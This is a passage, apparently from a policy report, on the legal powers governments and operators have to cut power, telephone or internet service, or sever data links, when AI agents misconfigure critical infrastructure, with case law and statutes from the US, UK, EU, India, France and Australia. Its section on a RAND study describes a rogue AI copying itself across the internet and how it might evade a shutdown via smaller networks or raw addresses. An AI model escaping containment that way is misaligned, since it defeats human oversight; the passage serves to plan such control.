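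ERCOT ordered several more cuts, for a total of 10,500 MW by about 02:00. The frequency fell as low as 59.302 Hz, just above the level that would have triggered automatic load shedding. It rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with 4 minutes and 37 seconds to spare. ERCOT said that a complete collapse could have taken weeks to repair.

The cut still did great harm. It grew to 20,000 MW later that day, which Texas RE describes as the largest controlled cut of its kind in US history. Many companies had so few circuits left to cut that they could not rotate the outages between neighbourhoods. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold.

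ERCOT acted in time partly because its staff could see the frequency falling, knew what would happen after nine minutes, and had a remedy that directly addressed the cause. In the test case, the operators would probably have none of these advantages at 02:05.

### What happens to an operator who cuts supply

An operator who sheds load knowingly harms some customers to prevent a larger blackout that might never happen. If the cut works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. The 2004 inquiry raised the concern that this would make operators hesitate, and recommended shielding those who shed load under approved guidelines "from liability or retaliation". It also asked regulators to state publicly that such a cut does not mean the operator has failed.

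Congress made the reliability standards mandatory in 2005 but did not give grid operators general protection from liability for cutting supply. Their protection comes mostly from state law. Electricity companies usually sell power on terms that state regulators have approved, and these terms often exclude or limit claims over interruptions, though many allow claims of gross negligence.

The lawsuits after the Texas storm show how far this protection can extend. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, a state's protection against being sued. In 2025 the same court rejected customers' claims that the companies carrying out ERCOT's cuts had intentionally created a nuisance. It also found the customers' gross negligence claims inadequate as written, but allowed them to revise those claims. The companies had been following instructions in a measured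 emergency. Someone who blacked out a town because some software was behaving oddly would have a much weaker defence. The inquiry's proposed shield would not obviously help them, since no approved guideline calls for load shedding in that situation.

### The European code

The European Union's emergency and restoration code, Regulation 2017/2196, gives transmission operators similar powers but states more clearly when they may use them. An operator may manually disconnect demand to resolve overloads or low voltage, or when its reserves can't hold the frequency. It tells the local distribution companies how much demand to cut, and they must cut it "without undue delay". Within 30 days, the operator must report to its regulator why it made the cut and what effect it had.

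The code also requires automatic disconnection. Continental Europe's grid normally runs at 50 Hz, and its schemes first cut 5% of demand when frequency falls to 49 Hz. By 48 Hz they should have cut about 45% in total, in at least six steps.

Under another EU regulation, 2017/1485 on the operation of transmission systems, the grid enters an "emergency state" if the operator loses essential tools, such as those for monitoring the grid or controlling its switches, for more than 30 minutes. If AI agents knocked out those tools, the operator could declare an emergency while the frequency and voltage were still normal. It could then use other parts of its emergency plan, but it could manually disconnect customers only if there were also an overload, low voltage or a frequency problem. The rule would not apply if the tools kept working while the agents changed settings, as they seem to in the test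 case.

### Acting on suspicion

The North American standards allow an operator to act before something breaks. Each transmission operator must ensure that the state of the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or power plant failed next. NERC's definition of this assessment covers the known condition of protection systems, so engineers who know that the protection settings on a line are wrong can calculate whether the next fault would cause an overload. If the assessment shows a breach of a limit, NERC requires the operator to start its plan for correcting the breach, even if every customer still has power.

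The word "known" is a problem because at 02:05 the engineers may know that some settings have changed but not which ones or what the new values are, so they can't calculate the effect. Under an older NERC standard, TOP-004-2, an operator who entered an "unknown operating state", for which nobody had worked out valid limits, had to treat it as an emergency and return to proven limits within 30 minutes. That standard lapsed when the rules approved in 2015 took effect. The current duty to maintain reliability is broad enough to cover the same situation, but an operator who relied on it would have to argue the case without an explicit rule to cite.

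Load shedding would be a poor response even if it were lawful. It relieves a grid that is short of power or overloaded, and in the test case the grid may be neither.

Operators can also take the more serious step of separating a healthy area from its neighbours by opening the lines that connect them. An earlier standard, TOP-004-2, expressly let operators do this to protect their own area when staying connected put them in imminent danger of breaching a limit. Under the current standards, they would have to rely on their general duty to maintain reliability, and would have to inform the coordinator if the separation could cause an emergency. The coordinator could order them to stay connected.

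Separation also carries risks. Suppose an area uses 10,000 MW and generates 8,000 MW, importing the rest. Cutting it off would create a 20% imbalance, and automatic load shedding would probably black out about 2,000 MW of demand. If the area generated only 7,000 MW, the imbalance would be 30%, more than the load-shedding scheme is required to handle. The faulty instructions travel over data links, so opening power lines would not stop agents already running inside the area. Separation would protect the area from blackouts in neighboring areas, but an operator would need evidence that these were likely before accepting the risks.

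### Cutting the data link

An electricity company needs no emergency legal powers to disconnect its own software. It can stop the agents, close their link to the software supplier, block remote changes to protection settings and send staff to check the equipment. It can do this on suspicion alone, because it is only deciding how to run its own systems. The supplier might claim breach of contract, but very few contracts would forbid a customer to stop software from altering its safety equipment.

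Many companies should also have the technical means, because NERC's cybersecurity standards require them to be able to detect and disable a supplier's remote access to their more important grid-control systems. Since April 2026, similar rules have covered many less important systems. These rules would help less if the agents ran on the company's own computers.

The company must still monitor the grid. Under TOP-001-6, transmission operators and balancing authorities need backup routes within their main control centres for exchanging live data with their coordinator and with each other. They must test these routes every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if a test fails. The company should cut only the supplier's link, because cutting every outside connection would also cut off this data. It must also notify the coordinator of planned outages of control equipment and communication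 channels, and of unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more.

If the agents also process alarms or help staff monitor the grid, stopping them could leave control room staff unaware of some problems. In 2003, FirstEnergy's staff worked for more than an hour without realising that their alarms had failed. A company that deliberately switches off its agents knows what it has lost, so it can assign people to take over that work or ask the coordinator to watch its area.

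A coordinator's authority to order all the companies in its area to cut their data links to a software company is less clear. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of equipment on the high-voltage grid, such as a line, a transformer or a circuit breaker. A data link does not fit this definition well. The coordinator would have clearer authority to order companies to take a badly protected line out of service, but doing this at many companies at once could destabilise the grid.

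The coordinator could also instruct companies to keep particular circuit breakers in their present state and leave them to work out that this required stopping the agents. A company would struggle to find grounds to refuse such an instruction. Most would probably welcome a call about what was happening elsewhere, and would cut the link without asking whether the coordinator had the authority to order it.

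## Government powers to suspend telephone and internet service

A telephone company can stop AI agents in its own network without anyone's permission, just as an electricity company can. A government needs legal authority to step in if the company hesitates, or if officials want to cut service across a whole area. Many countries have such powers, but legislators mostly wrote them with human users in mind, such as enemy agents, rioters or bombers who set off devices by mobile phone. In the telephone variant of the test case, the harm comes from software inside the network, and cutting off customers would leave that software running.

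### Section 706 of the US Communications Act

The President's powers over communications come mainly from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The section has its roots in the Radio Act of 1912, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, describes the section as rarely if ever invoked. "Rarely" seems more accurate than "never", because President Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. President Truman revoked the order in 1947.

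*Title 47* of the U.S. Code gives the President separate powers over radio and wire communications. To use the radio power, the President must normally proclaim a war, a threat of war, or a state of "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". He can also use it to preserve US neutrality. If he considers it necessary for national security or defence, he may then close any radio station, have its equipment removed, or hand the station to a federal department to run. A mobile phone mast would probably count as a station because it works by radio.

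Congress added the President's power over wire communications in January 1942. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) had endorsed the idea eleven days after Pearl Harbor, and the law's wording reflects the concern with war. The President must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", so a disaster alone does not qualify, however severe. He may then close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control.

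The President's power over wire communications ends six months after the war or threat of war does. The section allows Congress to end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which does not require the President's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision makes it doubtful that such a resolution would bind him. The section sets no expiry date for the power over radio communications.

Both powers are quick to use on paper. Section 706 requires no notice, consultation or hearing. Once the President has made the necessary proclamation and findings, the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can exercise the powers on his behalf. A company that wilfully disobeys section 706 faces a fine of at most $5,000, compared with the $20 million a day proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act. An individual can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they meant to injure the United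 States or help a foreign nation.

Owners are entitled to compensation when the government uses or controls their equipment, but the section does not provide for it when the government only closes a station.

Critics find the section too vague. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* describes proposals by one critic, Conaty, for clearer definitions of "war" and "national emergency", strict time limits, and oversight by courts and Congress. Conaty addresses a neighbouring subsection that lets the President give some messages priority in wartime, but the objections apply at least as well to the power to close stations.

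### Whether section 706 reaches the internet

No court has ruled on whether the President could use section 706 to shut down internet service. The question hardly matters for mobile internet, because closing cell towers would cut off data along with calls. The dispute is mainly about the section's power over wire communications.

The argument that section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 covers the internet starts with the Act's definition of wire communication, which includes signals sent by "wire, cable, or other like connection" and the facilities and services that go with them. Fibre-optic cable easily fits this definition. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, a 2011 White House report asserted that two presidential offices could legally control private communications systems in wars and other national emergencies.

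One argument against applying the wire power to the internet is that Congress in 1942 was thinking of telephone exchanges and telegraph offices, not a network that carries banking, medical records and most of the country's news. Courts increasingly expect Congress to use clear words when it grants a power of great economic and political importance. A shutdown of that size would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *47 C.F.R. Part 202* describes section 706 as a power for "wartime emergencies", which is narrower than the radio power but fits the wire power well.

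The text probably allows the President to close a fibre line or a telephone exchange in wartime. A data centre running an AI model would be much harder to describe as a "facility or station for wire communication", because its computers depend on communication but mostly do other work.

Members of Congress have tried both to define the power and to remove it. In 2010 Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper proposed a bill under which the President could have declared a cyber emergency and imposed emergency measures on the owners of vital computer systems. Opponents called it an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that their bill was more precise than the power section 706 already gave the President. Their 2011 version stated that no official could shut down the internet. Neither bill became law. In 2020 Senator Rand Paul and Representative Tulsi Gabbard introduced bills to remove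 the President's powers over communications from section 706, which also failed. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, checked for updates in April 2026, still contains both the radio and the wire power.

### Procedure 303 and mobile shutdowns

For a smaller area, such as a tunnel or a city, federal officials have a separate arrangement, Standard Operating Procedure 303, which grew out of a badly handled shutdown. After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels in case someone tried the same there. They did not warn the mobile companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a report by NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advised the President, concluded that this had caused disorder when people most needed their phones.

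It is unclear even who ordered the shutdown. The committee described it as a federal precaution. But a press report from that month, quoted on the mailing list of the North American network engineers' group NANOG, attributed the decision in two of the tunnels to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. The Department of Homeland Security said that the federal body responsible for emergency communications had made no recommendation.

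Procedure 303, approved in March 2006, was meant to prevent a repeat. It divides the work as follows:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides to request a shutdown.
2. The National Coordinating Center for Communications (NCC) checks that the request is genuine and asks a set of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary.
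3. The NCC notifies the mobile companies in the area, and they switch off the service.
4. When the danger has passed, the NCC runs a similar process to restore it.

CISA's *National Coordinating Center for Communications* explains that the NCC is now part of the federal cybersecurity agency, and its watch office leads the response to communications emergencies.

NCC's *SOP 303* (2009), a redacted version of the procedure, gives some idea of how the requests work. In what appear to be the steps for restoring service, the NCC asks the official on the phone to fax a signed form within an hour. Meanwhile, staff can prepare map overlays and PowerPoint slides of the area to be restored. In the published steps, the call comes before the paperwork, which is sensible in an emergency but makes it very important to recognise a genuine caller.

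Procedure 303 does not seem to give anyone the power to compel a mobile company to shut down service. Midpage (2015), a legal research service, describes shutdowns under the procedure as voluntary, so a company that agrees to one might be exposed to legal claims. In its *Wireless Shutdown Comments*, the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that communications law forbids carriers to make such shutdowns and that the First Amendment forbids the government even to request them. An order under section 706 would at least give the company a statute to cite in its defense.

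Bankston (2012) also objects that no court is involved before or after the shutdown. A suspected bomb would leave almost no time for a hearing beforehand, but that urgency does not explain the lack of a review the next day.

In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours in response to a planned protest. A large protest had disrupted several stations the previous month, after a transit police officer shot and killed a man named Charles Hill. BART did not need a mobile company's agreement because it controlled the underground equipment. The shutdown also prevented passengers who had nothing to do with the protest from making calls.

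A 2013 California law normally requires state and local agencies to get a court order before interrupting communications for public safety. In an extreme emergency they may interrupt service first, but they must generally apply for the order within six hours.

The BART shutdown also led EPIC to ask for the text of Procedure 303. The Department of Homeland Security replied in August 2012 that it could find no such record, and EPIC sued. A federal judge ordered the Department to release the procedure in November 2013, but the appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in February 2015. The Department had argued that anyone who knew the verification steps could impersonate an official or block a genuine shutdown, and that a bomb might go off as a result. The appeals court accepted that releasing the procedure could endanger lives, and held that the Department did not have to identify whose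 lives were at risk. The Department released a little more of the text in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

The Department's concern about impersonation is reasonable, but secrecy can delay a decision because a state official who has never seen the questions has to find the answers during the emergency.

### The British and Indian rules

Section 132 of the UK's Communications Act 2003 lets the Secretary of State order a suspension without a war or declared emergency. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that the suspension is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The order goes to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then direct the company. India's rules, issued in November 2024 under its Telecommunications Act 2023, let senior civil servants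 decide and set much tighter deadlines.

| | United Kingdom, section 132 | India, 2024 suspension rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising officer | The Secretary of State, acting through Ofcom | The top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry; if that is not feasible, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank |
| Grounds | A threat to public safety or public health, or national security | A public emergency or public safety, together with a listed interest such as public order or the security of the state |
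| Confirmation deadline | None | 24 hours for an order by the stand-in official, or it lapses |
| Duration | Indefinite unless the direction provides otherwise | At most 15 days |
| Review | The company can object to Ofcom after the direction takes effect | A committee of senior officials reviews the order within five days |

The Indian rules handle urgency well. A less senior official can issue an order in the middle of the night, but it lapses the next day unless a superior confirms it. Officials must also publish the order with their reasons. But the review committee consists of civil servants from the same government, so a deadline for review does not ensure that the reviewers are sceptical. India has remained one of the world's heaviest users of shutdowns.

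The British power is more flexible. Ofcom can suspend a company's right to provide a network or service, or restrict that right "in the respects set out in the direction". It can delay when the direction takes effect, apply it to only part of a network, and require the company to compensate its customers. It must hear the company's objections as soon as practicable afterwards. A company that keeps operating in breach of the direction commits an offence under the next section, *Powers to deal with emergencies*.

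The two-stage chain of command adds some delay. Ofcom must obey the Secretary of State, but it also has to work out which direction to give, and the Act sets no deadline for this.

### The French ruling on TikTok

In May 2024, during deadly riots in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia, the French Prime Minister ordered a block on TikTok there without a specific statute authorizing it. The government said rioters were using the app. An urgent-applications judge refused to lift the block, which ended after two weeks.

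On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the block had been unlawful. It accepted that in exceptional circumstances a Prime Minister may suspend a service without express permission in legislation, but only under three conditions. The events must be grave enough to make the suspension indispensable, no less restrictive measure can be immediately available, and the suspension may last only as long as the authorities need to find and introduce one. The government had not met these conditions because it imposed a complete block for an indefinite period and did not tie its length to the search for an alternative.

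Under this test, a government can cut access immediately if no better measure is ready, but it must start looking for one at once. The ruling came more than ten months after the block ended, so it could only guide governments considering a block in the future.

### How quickly a country can disappear

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers disconnected from the global network one after another within half an hour. The monitoring company Renesys saw them withdraw about 3,500 routes, the announcements that other networks use to reach them. Vodafone, one of the mobile operators, said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply with the government's order.

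The government could cut service quickly, with a few phone calls, because a handful of companies carried nearly all the traffic and each depended on a government licence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at about $90 million over five days, excluding wider losses to businesses that relied on the internet.

On 29 September 2025, the Taliban authorities cut Afghanistan's fibre-optic connections, and internet traffic fell almost to nothing. Mobile calls largely failed as well, because the phone companies sent them over the same fibre. Banks and airports could not work normally, and United Nations staff fell back on radio and a few satellite links. Service returned after about 48 hours. Officials who expect phones to keep working during an internet shutdown should check which cables the phones use.

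The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. The count includes blocks on individual platforms as well as complete blackouts, and most of the shutdowns were more limited than Egypt's or Afghanistan's. Governments usually say they are protecting national security, keeping public order or stopping false rumours. Some, including Iraq's and Syria's, have cut the internet to stop pupils cheating in exams.

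Human-rights groups object that shutdowns punish everyone for what a few people might do, and often hide what the government is doing. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) notes that shutdowns make it harder to document atrocities and, in war zones, to find safe routes out. Shutdowns also disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses. A few people get around them with satellite terminals or foreign SIM cards, but most cannot.

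Critics object that shutdowns can hide abuses and harm bystanders. The first objection has little force when a government is trying to stop a malfunctioning AI system, but the second still applies in full, because a shutdown can keep a patient from calling an ambulance whatever the government's motives. Governments have also ordered so many shutdowns on thin pretexts that people may not believe a government that cites a real technical emergency.

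### Shutting down the global internet to stop an AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) covers whether the United States could shut down the whole internet on its own and at short notice. In its scenario, which is far more extreme than the test case, an AI system has spread around the world, threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and uses the internet to copy itself and coordinate the copies. Vermeer examined three methods and doubted that any would work reliably.

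The internet consists of many separate networks that use the border gateway protocol to share which addresses they can reach. If all of the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Egypt's providers did roughly this for one country. Doing it globally would require control over many companies outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

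Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Vermeer considers this perhaps the more feasible option. At the top of the system are 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other machines store their answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. People need names to find websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

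More than 1,000 internet exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to cut every connection on any useful timescale, because satellites and private links would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt industrial control systems, finance and public safety.

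Vermeer's assessment is preliminary and rests on reasoning that nobody could test by experiment. Vermeer's pessimism also depends on assuming a very capable adversary. The agents in the test case may not be trying to evade anyone, so cutting a single link might stop them. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks, and concluded that governments could do more if they coordinated with partners before a crisis.

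Section 706 covers only stations and facilities "within the jurisdiction of the United States", so it would not authorize a President to shut down most of the global internet's backbone.

### The telephone variant

Suppose that the altered settings at the telephone companies make calls fail in some cities while the cause is still unknown.

The wire power is the obvious one to try, because the control software runs on machines joined by cables. The President could use it only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An official who suspected in the first hour that a hostile government was responsible might recommend a proclamation, but a suspicious software failure is weak evidence of a threat of war, and a mistaken proclamation could itself be dangerous. As with section 215A, evidence that the failure was an accident would weaken the case for the order.

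The trigger for the radio power fits much better, because the failure of several telephone networks could be a public peril or a national emergency whatever the cause. But the power covers the wrong equipment, since shutting the masts would stop customers from calling ambulances while the agents carried on changing settings in the wired part of the network. A government lawyer might argue that the President could instead take control of the masts and run them without the agents, but this would help only if the masts could work independently of the software behind them.

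Procedure 303 is no better suited to this case. It was designed to stop a signal from reaching a bomb, and every step leads to less mobile service. It also relies on mobile companies to carry out the request, and they may have lost reliable control of their own networks.

British officials would find it easiest to act, because the failure threatens public safety and section 132 does not require malice. Ofcom could restrict a company's right to operate, perhaps by allowing it to provide service only with the agents disconnected. Ofcom might even be able to direct the AI supplier, because the section covers anyone who "makes associated facilities available", and the Act defines these to include services that make it possible to provide a network. Software that controls a telephone network arguably fits that definition, but the argument is untested. A supplier with no presence in Britain could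 also ignore the direction.

Indian officials would have to link the failure to one of the listed interests, such as the security of the state, which seems possible. But their rules provide for suspending a service, and they would need to suspend only the software while keeping the service running. A French government would also struggle to justify suspending calls under the Conseil d'État's test, since disconnecting the agents is an obvious and less restrictive alternative. It could justify a wider suspension only if nobody could disconnect the agents immediately.

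In the electricity version of the test case, officials might also want a telecommunications company to block the link between the forty electricity companies and their AI supplier. In Britain, Ofcom could probably restrict the telecommunications company's right to carry that traffic. In the United States, the government's power over wire communications would again require a threat of war, although the electricity companies could cut the link themselves.

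In the telephone variant, officials may also struggle to deliver an order, since even the federal service that gives emergency calls priority runs over the commercial networks. CISA maintains a shortwave radio programme, SHARES, for when ordinary communications fail, but it helps only if somebody at the company is listening. Orders would also be harder to authenticate, because the NCC can't safely confirm one by ringing back the number on its list if the agents can alter how calls are routed.

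## Emergency powers that cover several sectors

The Australian government can give orders to companies in 11 sectors, from energy to food, under Part 3A of its main infrastructure law. British ministers can make temporary laws in an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order federal agencies to disconnect equipment. All three powers can cover at least some accidental failures. But Australia and Britain seem never to have used theirs, and CISA's orders do not bind private companies.

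The British government is also seeking a power to direct companies on national security grounds, through a bill that was not yet law at the end of November 2026.

| Question | Australia: Part 3A | UK: emergency regulations | UK: proposed directions | US: CISA directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders? | The head of the Home Affairs department, once the Minister authorises it | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | The Secretary of State | CISA's Director |
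| Whom does the order bind? | Companies that own, operate or manage infrastructure in 11 sectors | Anyone in the UK whom the regulations cover | Companies under the UK's network security rules | Federal civilian agencies |
| What triggers it? | A serious incident that no other regulatory system can handle | A threat of serious damage and an urgent need for new rules | A compromised system, or the threat of one, that puts national security at risk | A known or reasonably suspected threat to an agency's information security |
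| What may it require? | Information or specified acts; in cyber incidents, a government agency can step in | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could require | Specified acts or omissions | Any lawful action on an agency's systems |
| How long does it last? | 20 days at most, renewable | 30 days at most, and only 7 without Parliament's approval | The government has announced no maximum | As short a time as practicable |
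| Who reviews it? | The courts, on limited grounds; a parliamentary committee receives reports | Parliament and the courts | The courts | The White House budget office oversees directives; there is no appeal procedure |

### Australia's Part 3A

The Australian Parliament added Part 3A to the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* in 2021. A flow chart from the Australian Department of Home Affairs shows how it works. The Secretary of Home Affairs, who is the department's most senior civil servant, applies to the Minister for Home Affairs for an authorisation. The Minister can give one only after finding that:

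- an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent
- it has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset
- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security
- no existing federal, state or territory system of regulation could provide a practical and effective response.

The mildest measure is an information-gathering direction, which requires a company to tell the government what is happening on its systems. The Secretary must believe that the information would help and that the demand is proportionate and technically feasible.

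An action direction orders a company to do something specific, such as disconnect a server, or to stop doing something. The Minister can authorise one only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. Disobeying is a criminal offence with a maximum penalty that includes two years in prison. A company that complies in good faith is immune from claims for damages. Section 215A of the US Federal Power Act does not expressly give that protection to a company that cuts off its customers.

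The strongest measure is an intervention request, which brings in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its staff may install software on the company's computers, alter data and disconnect machines from a network. The Minister must first conclude that an action direction would not work, and the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree to the request.

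Under Part 3A, the Minister can give an authorisation orally if writing it down would take too long, and can skip consulting the company if the delay would defeat the purpose. But official guidance, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), states that the Minister must exercise these powers personally, so nobody else can approve a direction while the Minister is out of contact.

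A company has limited scope to challenge a Part 3A decision. Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* exempted these decisions from the country's main judicial review statute. A court can still hear a claim that the Minister exceeded the power, but probably not before a disconnection takes effect.

Until 2024, Part 3A covered only cyber security incidents, which under the Act involve unauthorised access to computers or data, or unauthorised modification or impairment of them. Access is unauthorised if the person responsible is not entitled to it. This definition fits a human intruder better than an AI agent, which is not obviously a person and which the company has allowed into its control software.

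The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) extended information-gathering and action directions to incidents of any kind, including floods and accidents. Intervention requests still require a cyber security incident. The change originated in 2022, when hackers stole data on millions of customers from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Clare O'Neil, then Home Affairs Minister, complained publicly that the existing law was useless in a real incident. It let the government help stop an attack but not manage the consequences, such as the need to replace stolen identity documents.

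There seems to be no public record of a minister using Part 3A before or since. The law firm Lander & Rogers expected ministers to use it rarely, partly because they must follow prescribed steps while making a difficult technical and legal assessment. The requirement that the company be unwilling or unable to act probably limits its use just as much, because most companies under attack want help and will do what the government suggests.

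### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The emergency powers in Part 2 of the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* depend on a very broad definition of emergency. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of energy, water, food or money, to communications, to transport or to health services. A storm or a faulty software update can therefore qualify if the likely consequences are serious enough.

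Under Part 2, a minister can order a company to disconnect something only if emergency regulations, which are temporary laws, give the minister the power to issue such orders. The orders can be written or oral. Normally the King makes the regulations on the advice of ministers. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them instead, as the Scottish Government explains in its guidance on emergencies.

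The Act sets three conditions for making new rules: an emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; the rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it; and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers can duplicate a power that already exists in another statute if relying on that statute would risk serious delay, or if finding out whether it applies would take too long.

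The UK Parliament's *Part 2 Emergency powers* requires whoever makes emergency regulations to begin them with a formal statement. The statement must describe the emergency and declare that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can do. They can requisition or destroy property, forbid travel and override existing statutes, but they cannot ban strikes, impose military service or amend the Human Rights Act. This breadth worried some MPs during the bill's passage, and they proposed a list of constitutional Acts that regulations could never alter, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2003). Their list drew on ideas from the campaign groups Justice and Liberty. The final Act protects only the Human Rights Act and its own Part 2 from amendment by regulations.

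Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days after they are presented unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire 30 days after the day they were made. Ministers can then make new ones if the conditions still hold.

No government has used Part 2 in more than 20 years. Governments declared 12 states of emergency, mostly because of strikes, under the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which Part 2 replaced. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes Part 2 as a last resort for the most serious emergencies, and the conditions on necessity and urgency make it hard to use in less serious or less urgent situations.

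The response to COVID-19 shows why ministers prefer other laws to Part 2. In March 2020 the government argued that Part 2 was unsuitable because it had known about the virus early enough to pass an ordinary Act. It relied instead on existing public health law and the new Coronavirus Act. An ordinary Act also suits ministers because, unlike emergency regulations, it need not expire after a month and judges cannot quash it.

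Many industries also have their own emergency statutes. Under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989, the Secretary of State can direct a licensed electricity company, after consulting it, to take a particular action to mitigate a civil emergency. In the test case, the Secretary of State could use this power to direct each company to cut its link to the AI supplier. Part 2 would be more useful if the failure spread to several sectors or if the supplier itself had to act. Such a failure would also be sudden, so it would meet the urgency condition better than the pandemic did.

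### National-security directions in the UK's cyber bill

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would let the Secretary of State give orders to companies without first making regulations. On 24 November 2026, the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, ministers will need to make regulations to bring this power into force.

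The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes the bill as it stood in March 2026. The Secretary of State could issue a direction only if they considered that a "security or operational compromise" of a network or information system, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. The direction would also have to be necessary and proportionate. It could require a company to do something or to stop doing something, and would set a deadline.

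The *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) says that "operational compromise", in the bill's part on security regulations, covers, among other things, anything that compromises a system's integrity, availability or operation. The phrase does not suggest an attacker, and if it means the same in the part on directions, altered protection settings would qualify. It is harder to tell whether an accident creates a risk to national security. A nationwide blackout surely does, but a fault at a few small companies might not, and the government's own examples all involve hostile states.

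The power would cover companies in energy, transport, health and drinking water, along with many of their technology suppliers:

- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner
- companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from household appliances
- medium and large managed service providers, which run IT systems for other businesses
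- critical suppliers that a regulator has designated.

An AI supplier might count as a managed service provider. If it didn't, a regulator would have to designate it as a critical supplier before the emergency.

The consultation rule could also cause delay. The Secretary of State would have to consult the company first unless doing so would be contrary to national security. The bill has no separate exception for urgency, whereas section 215A requires consultation only to the extent practicable. A minister could argue that delay would harm national security, but it would be better to state this in the bill.

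A company that ignored a direction would risk a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 a day if it continued to disobey. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary of State would have to notify the company and consider its response, so during an emergency the government would have to rely on the threat of a fine. Peers have also added a clause on AI agents, which Miller's *Cyber security* describes as a power to gather information. The government resisted a separate "kill switch" amendment, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

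### CISA's emergency directives

CISA has repeatedly used its power to order disconnections. Section 3553(h) of title 44 of the U.S. Code lets it issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. Officials don't need to know the cause, and even an unexploited vulnerability is enough.

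An emergency directive can require any lawful action on a federal agency's information systems, including systems that a contractor runs for it. According to CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024), Congress gave this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and delegated it by statute to CISA's Director. Federal agencies must comply, but directives do not apply to national security systems or to systems that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies operate.

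On Sunday 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations used to monitor their networks. That night, CISA directed agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon on Monday. Doing so left agencies without a monitoring tool when they needed to look for intruders, but the intruders could have used it against them.

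The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, had been distributing the code since the spring. CISA ordered a disconnection within hours of the discovery, but by then the hackers had been inside some agencies' networks for months.

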